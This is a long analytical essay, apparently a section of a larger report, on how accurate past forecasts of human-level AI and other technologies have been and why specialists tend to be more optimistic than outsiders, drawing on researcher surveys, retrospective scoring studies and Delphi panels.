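Muehlhauser argues that some of the most quoted predictions give an exaggerated picture. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work that a man can do", but he wrote this in a passage about how people and machines would share the work. He expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. Muehlhauser suggests that Simon therefore may not have meant human-level AI. Simon could also have meant it, because people would have a comparative advantage wherever their disadvantage was smallest, even if machines were better at everything.

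Another famous quotation may have been made up. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in Life magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and other researchers complained that Darrach had made up quotations. Darrach also described a robot travelling through the halls in a demonstration that never took place. Grace nevertheless found Darrach listed in the 2012 database under "expert authority".

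A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what ordinary researchers thought. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. By Muehlhauser's account, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years. If the answers in the middle group were spread evenly, the median was about 40 years, twice the proverbial 20. The 59% who expected it by 2022 were too early. The 42% who expected it later may still be right, or may even have predicted too late a date.

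About a quarter of the people in Michie's survey expected human-level AI within twenty years, while all six of the early public predictions in the database were for less than thirty years. We would expect this selection effect if optimists were more likely than sceptics to publish dates. Muehlhauser noticed that the great majority of early AI publications contain no forecast, and that sceptics had less reason to write one. One sceptic was Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had helped to organise the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field. In 1961 he suggested that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, which would be very hard to invent.

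Muehlhauser concludes that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that some but not all of the earliest researchers shared it. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as likely in the medium term, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn their colleagues that inflated expectations could end in disaster. Muehlhauser read or skimmed a few histories and did not search systematically, so this is an informed impression. It does fit the near-absence of dated forecasts between 1971 and 1992, since a field that kept promising AI in twenty years should have left more of them.

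The proposal for the Dartmouth workshop is the best reason to distrust the insiders of this period. It suggested that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. Armstrong and colleagues judged that the best-qualified people alive had made this plan carefully and were still very wrong. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, correctly predicted in 1965 that the field's optimism would fade. But Armstrong and colleagues chose both predictions because they were famous, and an outsider's correct prediction is more likely to become famous if the insiders were wrong.

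### When a constant distance is not a mistake

Even if forecasts had always put AI twenty years away, that would not prove that any forecaster had made an error. Suppose human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year that begins without it. The chance that it has not arrived after *n* years is 0.966ⁿ, which falls to about one half when *n* is 20. A forecaster in 1960 who knew the yearly chance would correctly give AI even odds of arriving by 1980. If it had not arrived by then, the yearly chance would still be 3.4%, so the even-odds date would move to 2000, and if 2000 also passed without AI, to 2020. The chance that all three dates would pass without AI is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight.

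A longer list of failed forecasts can look much worse without being stronger evidence. If someone had made the same forecast every year from 1960 to 2000, all 41 forecasts would fail if AI did not arrive by 2020. The chance of that is still one in eight, because the forecasts cover overlapping periods and all depend on when AI arrives.

This defence works only for people who mean that AI has an even chance of arriving within twenty years. With a yearly chance of 3.4%, AI has a 16% chance of arriving within five years and a 12.5% chance of taking more than sixty, so nobody should be confident that it will take about twenty. Good's 1959 forecast gave a range of roughly 13 to 30 years, but under these assumptions AI would have only a 28% chance of arriving within that range. The defence doesn't apply to Minsky, who was "convinced" that a generation would be enough.

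It also assumes the yearly chance stays the same, which depends on what AI still needs. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between grind, which is progress through sustained work and money, and insight, which requires an unexpected idea. If AI needs only grind, each year of work should bring it closer, and a forecast that stays twenty years ahead suggests someone misjudged the amount of work. If it needs an insight, a constant yearly chance is more plausible. Mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, and a decade without a proof doesn't show that one is ten years closer.

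In practice nobody knows the yearly chance of AI arriving, and a long wait is evidence that it is low. Suppose a forecaster in 1960 thinks the chance is equally likely to be 3.4% or 1%. The forecaster should then give AI an even chance of arriving within about 35 years. The probability of sixty years without AI is about 13% if the yearly chance is 3.4%, but 55% if it is 1%. By 2020 the forecaster should therefore put about 81% on the lower figure, and the wait with even odds should have grown to about 54 years. Without other evidence, a sensible forecaster's predicted date would move back by more than a year, on average, for each year that passed. If the predicted wait stays at 35 years or shrinks, the forecaster must have seen progress that offsets the delay.

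### Researcher surveys since 2016

The best check on whether the predicted dates for AI are still receding is a series of researcher surveys that AI Impacts and its collaborators began in 2016. The surveys ask when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says that almost all of its questions are identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so changes in wording cannot account for the changes in the answers between those years. The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but its results appeared only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the dates at which the researchers' combined answers reached a 50% chance of machines having this ability.

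| Survey | Date for a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives 2060 instead of 2059 for the 2022 survey, which makes no difference to the trend.

Between 2016 and 2024, the wait researchers predicted for AI fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. If it had stayed at 45 years, the 2024 survey would have produced a date of 2069 rather than 2042. Eight years of the drop were due to the passage of time, and the other 19 to researchers changing their minds. Since years without AI should by themselves push the predicted date later, the researchers must have seen considerably more progress than they expected in 2016. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023.

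Michie's survey makes the change more striking. His respondents in 1972 gave a median wait of about 40 years, and researchers in 2016 gave 45. The distance in surveys of researchers may therefore have been roughly constant over those 44 years, but at around forty years, not twenty. Muehlhauser knew of no survey between 1972 and 2005, so nobody can tell what happened in between. Müller and Bostrom's survey, whose first results were published in 2014, gave a median of 2040 to 2050 (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016), sooner than the date researchers gave in 2016. It asked different people and used a different definition, so the gap doesn't show that opinion moved later between the two surveys. The AI Impacts respondents have only recently come to predict AI about twenty years ahead, the distance that had supposedly held across the field since the 1950s.

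The dates themselves are less certain than the direction in which they have moved. For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. After removing people who should not have been invited, it analysed 1,580 responses. People who reply to expert surveys may be unusually optimistic about the field, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. If that bias were about the same in each survey, it would make all the dates too early without creating a trend. A bias toward later dates may be growing. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less and less at the venues that supply the sample.

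The wording of the question affects the forecast even more. When respondents to the 2024 survey were asked about machines taking over every occupation, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. The two questions describe nearly the same situation, and the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the answers differ so much. A reader could use the same survey to argue that researchers expect human-level AI in 18 years or in 74. But the date for occupations has also moved earlier, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024.

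This doesn't show which survey was closest to the truth. If machines can do every task in 2042, the researchers in the 2016 survey predicted it 19 years too late. If it takes until 2080, both groups predicted it too early, as critics expect, but the researchers in the 2024 survey were further off.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published on AI or machine learning. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 24.3% expected AGI within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 22.3% said it already exists. The poll is too small to extend the AI Impacts series, and it defines AGI much more loosely, as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks.

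## How past technology forecasts scored across many fields

Unlike forecasts of human-level AI, many forecasts of other technologies have had time to succeed or fail. Since the 1970s, several researchers have checked forecasts from old books, surveys and government reports and counted how many came true. The share ranges from about one in twenty to more than three in four. Much of the difference comes from what each researcher counted as a success.

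A forecast that a technology will arrive in 1990 can be wrong about when it arrives or about whether it ever does. Scorers can measure the first kind of error in years, but the second can't be measured that way. In practice, nobody can distinguish a technology that will never arrive from one that is very late, so scorers have to count anything still missing when they check as the second kind of error. A forecaster can be good at predicting whether a technology will arrive but bad at predicting when, or the reverse. For example, a physicist may know which of five devices are possible without knowing how long they take to build.

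### Predictions with a deadline

The simplest test of past forecasts is to list what someone expected by a certain year and check which of those things exist. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in that period with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and specialists in a field did no better than other people. Wise found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions that things would stay the same, so too much faith in change does not explain the failures well.

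The best-known list of forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned professional futurist, and Anthony Wiener. It names 100 innovations as very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright asked eight people with backgrounds in industry and academia to grade each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters were thinking. An average grade of 2 or lower counted as accurate. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that fewer than half met this standard. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, puts the share at about 45%. The judges gave some of their best grades to the widespread use of computers in business and to satellite broadcasts received at home, and some of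 their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener scored 45% on their first list of a hundred innovations, but they seem to have expected a much higher score. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on the list. They also gave a second list of 25 less likely innovations, with odds that work out at between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they must have given each of the first hundred a chance above 83%. On that reading, they should have expected no more than about 17 failures, but they had about 55. Muehlhauser allows that he may have misread their intentions, because the book also disclaims any attempt to predict particular aspects of the future.

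Albright sorted the innovations into nine fields, including aerospace, defence, materials, health and biotechnology. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with about half or less in every other field. He thinks computing was easier to forecast because anyone could see in 1967 that its components were steadily becoming cheaper and more capable, and could extend the trend.

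Military forecasts show a similar divide. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 statements from the 1990s about technology that would exist by 2020 (or, in a few cases, 2025). The statements came from five sources, one of them an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored them from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as existing if any country had demonstrated a finished, tested system, put it on sale or used it in operations, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Statements about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. The lowest-scoring category, at 0.50, was weapons for targets in direct view, such as lasers and electromagnetic guns. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*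 (2025), written for the NATO Defense College, Kott and Perconti again put accuracy at 76% or better.

The scoring behind that figure was lenient in some ways and strict in others. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as a success if even one experimental system existed anywhere in the world, and they left out statements too vague to judge. But they also turned cautious statements into flat ones. When a source had written that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, they scored the claim that it would be available by 2020. So the failures don't show that the original writers were overconfident.

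They also summarise a small study that tested predictions from a 1981 Delphi survey, a method that questions experts over several rounds and shows them the group's answers in between. The experts predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen within thirty years and that the other nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the experts probably knew something, but not a great deal.

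Most lists are one-sided because they contain few predictions that something will not happen. If Kahn and Wiener privately expected an innovation in 1995 and it arrived in 1970, their prediction still counts as a success. Their predictions fail only when the innovation comes too late or never comes. Nobody counts the technologies that existed in 2000 but were missing from their list, although omitting them was also a failure of foresight. Kott and Perconti consider this a far more serious limitation of their own study than the vagueness of the statements.

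A forecaster's score can depend as much on who does the scoring as on the forecasts. Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were right. Dan Luu, who writes about computing, checked the Wikipedia list that one supporter had cited for this claim and found that 7% of the predictions on it were right.

### Predictions with a date

A team at the consulting firm now called Bryce Space and Technology counted a forecast as correct if it came true within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years. The team first used this rule on 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department. Kott and Perconti report that 38% to 39% of the forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of the longer ones did.

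Much of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from how the forecasts were scored. Suppose someone in 1996 predicted a device for 2020, and an army began using an experimental version in 2003. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success because the device existed by the deadline. The 30% rule would count it as a failure because the device arrived 17 years early, and the rule allows an error of only about seven years.

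*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) found that numerical methods gave the most accurate dates. Asking experts produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, and the paper concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen.

A larger study for Open Philanthropy casts doubt on this division of labour. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) examined 769 forecasts, each looking at least ten years ahead, from 16 reports published between the 1960s and 2000. The subjects ranged from population and food to space technology. Her team established the outcomes of 435 forecasts, of which 152 (35%) had succeeded under the 30% rule. Technology was not unusually hard to predict, with 47 successes among 128 forecasts, compared with 17 among 91 for the economy.

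Mullins reports both how many predicted events had happened and how many forecasts succeeded, so readers can separate the two kinds of error. The table omits two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each, and 12 forecasts she excluded as extreme cases.

| Method | Forecasts | Event had happened | Of those, on time | Average error where the event happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking experts | 58 | 19 (33%) | 10 (53%) | 6.3 years too late |
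| Writing scenarios | 128 | 64 (50%) | 40 (63%) | 0.8 years too late |
| Models | 107 | 63 (59%) | 41 (65%) | 1.4 years too late |
| Describing trends in words | 36 | 25 (69%) | 15 (60%) | 0.4 years too late |
| Extending numerical trends | 78 | 52 (67%) | 38 (73%) | 0.6 years too early |

A forecast was "too late" if the event came before its predicted date. Expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time and forecasts from numerical trends 49%, and most of that difference comes from errors about whether events would happen at all. The experts' success rate would have risen to about 24% if they had matched the trends on timing alone, and to about 35% if they had matched them only on whether events happened.

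This is the reverse of what Fye and colleagues found, but neither result is conclusive. Nearly all of the expert forecasts in Mullins's sample come from one survey that the RAND Corporation published in 1964, so they may reflect one group's mistakes. Forecasters also applied the methods to different subjects. Many of the numerical trends concerned population, which is easier to project than a series of inventions.

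Mullins concludes that every method did better than an uninformed guess, which she estimates would succeed 21% of the time. But the experts scored 17%, and her test could show only that they were not clearly worse than guessing. The 21% estimate is too high for a fair comparison with the experts, because it assumes that every event happens at some point within a 59-year period, and only a third of the events they predicted had happened. Uninformed guesses about the same events would have been right about 7% of the time, so the experts' dates were probably somewhat better than guesses.

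### Forecasts that drop out of the average

Both Mullins and Fye et al. conclude that predicted dates are as likely to be too late as too early. But Mullins's averages include only events that had happened, which leaves out 187 of her 423 forecasts. This weakens them as evidence against the claim that technologists predict too early.

The RAND survey shows how much this matters. Its experts look too pessimistic if we count only the 19 events that had happened, which came on average about six years before the predicted dates. The other 39 had not happened when Mullins reported in 2018. No forecast in her sample extends more than 36 years ahead, so the survey's predicted dates are no later than 2000, and those 39 events were at least 18 years overdue.

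Some of the 19 events came before their predicted dates and others after. On balance, the predictions for them were too late by about 119 years in total. Counting each missing event as 18 years overdue gives

(39 × 18 − 119) / 58 ≈ 10.

The average prediction is now about ten years too early instead of six years too late. One forecast, from an intelligence report of 2000, may be less overdue than the others, but this hardly changes the result. Some of the 39 may have predicted that things would stay as they were, and the team did not look for a later date when such predictions failed. Even so, seven genuinely overdue predictions would cancel out all of the apparent pessimism.

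The six years of pessimism may not be real either. Mullins counted "by 1984" as a prediction for 1984, so a technology that arrived in 1970 was scored as a 14-year error even though the prediction was true. Her team also matched some predictions to things that already existed. One prediction was that the military would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but soldiers had used the bazooka since 1942. The team suspected it had misunderstood the experts in such cases.

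NASA's forecasts are a better test of insiders, because its staff were predicting technology in their own field. All the forecasts in the table that describe trends in words come from a 1976 NASA report on space technology between 1980 and 2000. For the 25 events that had happened, the predicted dates were on average less than half a year too late. The other 11 had not happened, and if each was at least 18 years overdue, the average for all 36 becomes about five years too early. This is a real bias, but more than two-thirds of the predicted events had happened. Across NASA's two reports in the sample, 34 of 65 forecasts (52%) succeeded under the 30% rule, compared with 32% of forecasts from all other sources.

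### Promised treatments

Medical research provides a purer test of errors in predicting whether a breakthrough will happen. In 2003 Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis followed up 101 articles published in leading basic-science journals between 1979 and 1983. Each contained a clear promise that its findings would have a major use in treating or preventing disease. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) gives the results.

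| Stage reached | Number of the 101 |
|---|---|
| Tested in a published randomised trial | 27 |
| Positive result in at least one trial | 19 |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 |
| In wide clinical use | 1 |

After about twenty years, only 5% of the promised applications had reached licensed use. The scientists who made these promises were insiders writing about their own discoveries. But such promises are not timeline predictions, since they rarely include a date or a probability, and a scientist who writes that a finding could lead to a treatment is not claiming that it will. The study shows that a reader who took the promises as likely outcomes would have been badly wrong, but it does not show what the scientists believed.

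Most of the promises failed early, with 74 of the 101 never reaching a published randomised trial. Some were presumably bad ideas, but others may have been good ideas that nobody paid to test. Ioannidis reports that findings were ten times as likely to reach human experiments when the original article had an author from industry. Companies may have picked the better ideas, or their funding may have helped ordinary ones get further. Either way, the discoverers' predictions depended on what other people would do as well as on the discovery itself.

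### Energy costs

In energy, experts have made the opposite mistake. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared past forecasts of the cost of six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts, and the researchers produced the others by applying two simple rules to the data available in earlier years. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. Under Moore's law, in the general form they used, cost falls by a constant percentage each year.

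The rules did better than the experts, with ranges that contained the actual cost more often and central estimates that were closer to it. But every method underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector.

An invented example shows how this could mislead even a forecaster who understands the technology. Suppose each doubling of production cuts the cost of a device by 20%. A forecaster who expects production to grow eightfold, or three doublings, predicts that the cost will fall to 0.8³, or 51% of its present level. If subsidies make production grow 64-fold instead, or six doublings, the cost falls to 26%. The predicted cost is nearly twice the real one because the forecaster underestimated how many devices governments would pay for, despite being right about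 how quickly engineers learn.

Laura Diaz Anadon, a co-author of the study, warns in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covers one period and a group of related technologies. Because the six technologies all benefited from the same policies, they amount to fewer than six independent tests. Still, *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many projections remain too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries. Wind-power experts have also lowered their cost forecasts, partly because of five years of falling costs, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*.

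The experts were also overconfident. Meng and colleagues found that experts' ranges for costs in 2030 were generally narrower than the models' ranges. Reviews of older forecasts suggest the same problem. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) write in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that the true value too often falls outside the range that experts gave.

Even if experts are poor at predicting costs directly, they may still know things that help to predict them. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's components are and how much each installation has to be customised, then used the answers to estimate how quickly its cost should fall. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped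 the actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a very wide range would also overlap.

### Direction of error by field

| Study | What the forecasts were about | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American technology, 1890–1940 | under half fulfilled or on the way | no clear excess of predicted change |
| Albright | computing and communications by 2000 | about 80% right | some overprediction |
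| Albright | eight other fields by 2000 | about half right or less | overprediction |
| Fye and colleagues | technology in general | 38–39% on time up to ten years, 14% beyond | even, among events that happened |
| Mullins | technology, ten years or more ahead | 47 of 128 on time | too early in the RAND and NASA reports once overdue events count |
| Kott and Perconti | military technology by 2020 | 0.87 for information, 0.65 for physical systems | mostly overprediction, larger for physical systems |
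| Ioannidis | new medical treatments | 5 of 101 licensed | too optimistic about whether |
| Meng and colleagues | energy costs in 2019 | simple rules beat experts | too pessimistic |

Forecasters overpredict most for inventions that have to work for the first time in a body, a weapon or a machine. They overpredict much less in computing and communications, and they underestimated how far costs would fall for energy technologies that were already on sale. One explanation for all three patterns is that when a product already exists and improves every year, forecasters mainly have to judge the speed, and cautious people tend to assume that a fast trend will slow down. For an untried invention, the main risk is that it won't work at all. Forecasters who name a date have usually set that risk aside, and inventions that fail never arrive early to offset the late ones. This is an interpretation,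 and Kott and Perconti say that the reasons for the gap between information and physical systems are far from obvious.

Most of the forecasters in these studies were not insiders. Kahn and Wiener wrote about fields from medicine to aerospace without working in them, and many of Mullins's reports came from the United Nations and other bodies that predict the state of the whole world. The clearest insiders were NASA's staff, the medical researchers and the energy experts. NASA's staff expected too much progress and the medical researchers overestimated it by far more, while the energy experts expected too little. Moving every specialist's predicted dates later would therefore have made the energy forecasts worse.

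## Whether specialists are more optimistic than people outside the field, and why

Lists of past forecasts seldom include answers to the same question from both a specialist and a less specialised person, so they can't establish whether working close to a technology makes people more optimistic about it. Delphi surveys can allow this comparison when their organisers ask respondents how much they know about each topic.

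Comparing specialists' forecasts with other people's measures relative optimism, not accuracy. If specialists expect a device in 2005 and everyone else expects it in 2010, the specialists are more optimistic. If the device arrives in 2003, they are also more accurate.

### Comparing people by how much they know

Wise found that specialists in a field predicted no more accurately than other people, but this does not show whether they were more optimistic. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy. Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology less accurately than the technology itself. Knowing how a machine works may not help much in predicting how people will use it.

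The most direct evidence on optimism comes from the Austrian economist Gunther Tichy's *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (2002), which used a German Delphi survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998. According to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Technologie*, the Austrian survey asked 1,127 people from research, business, public administration and groups of users, in two rounds, about nearly 300 innovations for the following 15 years.

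Tichy found that the more respondents claimed to know about a subject, the more optimistic they were. Among those who gave themselves the top rating, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or public administration. The top group was most optimistic about whether an innovation would be realised, how novel it was, and whether their own country could lead in exploiting it. Tichy attributes this optimism to their personal involvement and their tendency to underestimate how hard it is to put an innovation into practice and get others to adopt it.

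He calls this a bias, but he measured only a gap between groups. He was writing four years into the Austrian survey's 15-year horizon, too early to check most of the answers. The gap was widest for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones, such as new ways of arranging work, which is surprising if one expects specialists to overrate the boldest ideas. The Austrian respondents as a whole doubted that organisational innovations were feasible, so part of the gap for those innovations may come from unusual caution among the less expert.

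Tichy recommends panels that mix top specialists with people who know less. In *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997) instead argued from a Japanese survey that panels made up only of experts would be more reliable. They too wrote before most of the forecasts had come due. The recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because specialists' answers could be better informed and more consistent but still all be several years too early.

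Repeating the questions does not necessarily remove specialists' optimism. *Der Einfluss der Expertise auf das Antwortverhalten in Delphi-Studien* (2001) analysed a German survey of more than 1,000 topics and found that the most expert respondents were the least willing to move towards the group's average. In most fields, less expert respondents were also more likely to drop out before the second round, so the specialists' answers counted for more. A second round can still make a panel more cautious. Yokoo and Koshiba found in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that the second round of a later Japanese survey delayed the predicted date by two or three years for about a fifth of the topics.

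### Japanese forecasts twenty years on

Japan has run large Delphi surveys about every five years since 1971, each looking roughly thirty years ahead. Panels of specialists later judged each topic fully realised, partly realised or not realised. The table combines topic counts from Yokoo's *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (2011) with results after about twenty years from the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011).

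| Survey | Topics | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Yokoo counts about 70% of the topics as having come true, but most of these came true only in part. Across the five surveys, only about 18% had fully come true after twenty years. That share fell from 28% to 10%, but the fall does not prove that the forecasters got worse, because later surveys included more basic science. Some of the unrealised topics had also not yet reached their predicted dates.

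The assessors did not compare predicted years with actual years, so we can't calculate from these figures how early or late the specialists were on average. Their predicted dates do seem to have been informative, because topics they expected sooner had generally come true more often than topics they expected later.

Respondents made errors in both directions. By the twenty-year check, 20% to 30% of the topics they had expected to come true later had already done so at least in part. In the 1992 survey, 46 life-science topics had predicted dates after 2010, and the assessors counted 29 of them as fully or partly realised by the end of 2009. Some of this apparent pessimism comes from generous marking. Yokoo lists 13 topics from that survey that arrived more than five years early, including a treatment for ageing based on an understanding of its mechanism and AI that imitates the brain's thought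 processes, but the assessors had marked all 13 as only partly realised.

Cloning is a clearer case of underprediction. Just before the announcement of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, the specialists in the sixth survey predicted that cloning livestock from body cells would become possible in 2015. Yokoo thinks taking the median answer hides the few people who see a breakthrough coming.

Forecasts about cancer showed the opposite error. The 1977 panel expected a practical way to stop cancer from spreading through the body by 1993. In later surveys, separate medicine and life science panels gave dates of 1999 and 2003 respectively in 1982, 2002 and 2005 in 1987, and 2007 and 2011 in 1992. From 1977 to 1992, the predicted wait stayed between 15 and 21 years. Critics attribute the same pattern to AI forecasts, and here it appears in surveys of specialists, not only in statements by people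 inclined to make public predictions.

These results still don't show whether outsiders would have done better. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), which runs the surveys, had noticed that specialists tend to rate their own fields highly, so in its eighth survey it gave them one questionnaire about their own field and another about fields they knew less well (*The 8th Science and Technology Foresight Survey Summary*, 2005). But the second questionnaire covered only the benefits of each area of research and Japan's standing in it, so the outsiders didn't predict any dates.

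### Optimists join, and money follows

Specialists could be more optimistic than other people because optimists are more likely to enter the field, even if working in it changes nobody's mind. Suppose that graduates' guesses about how long a technology will take are spread evenly between 10 and 50 years, and that only those who guess less than 20 choose to work on it. The average guess will be 30 years among all graduates but 15 within the field. If the technology takes 30 years, the graduates' average will be right and the field's will be 15 years too short.

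AGI researchers give earlier dates than other AI researchers, which fits this explanation. Collins, in *Overconfidence*, describes a 1999 study in which the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo invited people to enter a market where those who ranked high enough shared $50 and the rest lost money. They found that people entered more often when rank depended on skill than when it depended on luck, and that the effect was stronger among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. The experimental evidence is only an analogy, because the players were judging their own ability against that of their rivals, not how soon a technology would work.

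A second explanation is that early dates attract money and attention. The usual evidence is that public statements about AI give earlier dates than surveys do, but survey respondents can have this incentive too. NISTEP designed its eighth survey to help the government choose research priorities. In Austria, the survey results led directly to new support programmes, and most winning proposals in a new scheme for research centres were in fields the survey had identified as promising. A specialist who rated a field highly could therefore help it get funding, even if the answer received no publicity. Business respondents' extra optimism about economic leadership fits this motive, though it doesn't prove that any of them exaggerated.

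### Plans and wishes

People also underestimate how long their own work will take, a tendency called the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their undergraduate theses. The students predicted about 34 days on average and took about 56. Even when asked to assume that everything went as badly as it could, they predicted about 49 days on average. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

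In other experiments in the paper, people did not underestimate how long someone else would take. When they predicted how long their own work would take, they imagined the steps of a plan and paid little attention to how long similar work had taken before. An outsider cannot see the plan and has to rely mostly on those past times.

This explains why a product is late better than it explains why a forecast for a whole field is too early. A team leader who promises a working reactor in five years is in much the same position as the students. An AI researcher who predicts when anyone in the world will build AGI is mostly predicting other people's work, and so should be less prone to the students' error, unless they expect their own laboratory to get there first.

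Experience may reduce overconfidence where forecasters get regular feedback. *Financial Professionals' Overconfidence* compared financial forecasters' ratings of their own performance with their actual results, and found that those with more working experience were less overconfident, while those with recent successes were more overconfident. People working towards the first machine of its kind lack regular feedback, so experience may help them less.

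Wishing can have a similar effect. Desirability bias is the tendency to overestimate the probability of events one wants and underestimate the probability of events one fears. Philipp Ecken, Tobias Gnatzy and Heiko von der Gracht studied it among Delphi respondents in *Desirability bias in foresight* (2011). The bias is hard to isolate because people sometimes have good reason to expect what they want. In the Japanese surveys, topics that respondents had rated as less important came true less often. People put more money and effort into things they consider important, so a forecaster would have been right to give better odds to the topics rated more important.

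Forecasts of dangerous technologies are a better test of wishful thinking. If it were the main cause of early dates, people who fear a technology should expect it later than people who hope for it. Someone who fears AGI and expects it soon may be wrong, but not because of wishful thinking. Fear could still affect forecasts, since a person who wants others to prepare has a reason to stress the early end of the range.

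### Prototypes and the culture of deep learning

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* (2022) that much of the confidence of people who work on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on examples, is sincere and comes from the field's history and habits. Part of their explanation is that a working prototype can make a technology seem nearly finished.

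Narayanan and Kapoor argue that recognising images and predicting people's futures are different kinds of problem, and that simple statistical formulas are hard to improve on for the second. They are responding to a belief that the same methods can solve any learning problem if there are enough examples. Someone who believes this may take success in recognising images as a sign that predicting crime or job performance will soon follow.

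The history of neural-network research reinforces its researchers' optimism. For decades, others told them that their approach would fail, and then it succeeded. Many now regard an outsider's doubts as another uninformed objection. They also miss much of what jobs in medicine or social work involve, because they see experts in those fields mainly as people who label data. Narayanan and Kapoor compare them to an inventor of the typewriter who claims that it will make writers obsolete.

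The last step is turning a successful prototype into a product ready for the mass market. Narayanan and Kapoor say this often takes five or ten years, because designers keep encountering situations they did not foresee. Machine learning first became widespread in advertising and online recommendations, where mistakes do little harm, so its practitioners rarely had to deal with this delay. They got used to calling a problem solved once a system did well on a laboratory test. The delay has been long for self-driving cars, where a single failure can kill someone.

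Narayanan and Kapoor base this argument on their familiarity with the field. They did not interview a sample of researchers or score researchers' forecasts, and they grant that each of the beliefs contains some truth. Their argument also describes the most vocal people in the field better than the typical respondent to AI Impacts' survey of the same year, who still put human-level AI decades away.

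Narayanan and Kapoor warned against assuming that past trends would continue, but events since 2022 count against this part of their argument. Progress has led the surveyed researchers to forecast much earlier dates, and it surprised superforecasters even more than AI experts. An outsider who used the essay to dismiss insiders' forecasts of AI capabilities would probably have become less accurate.

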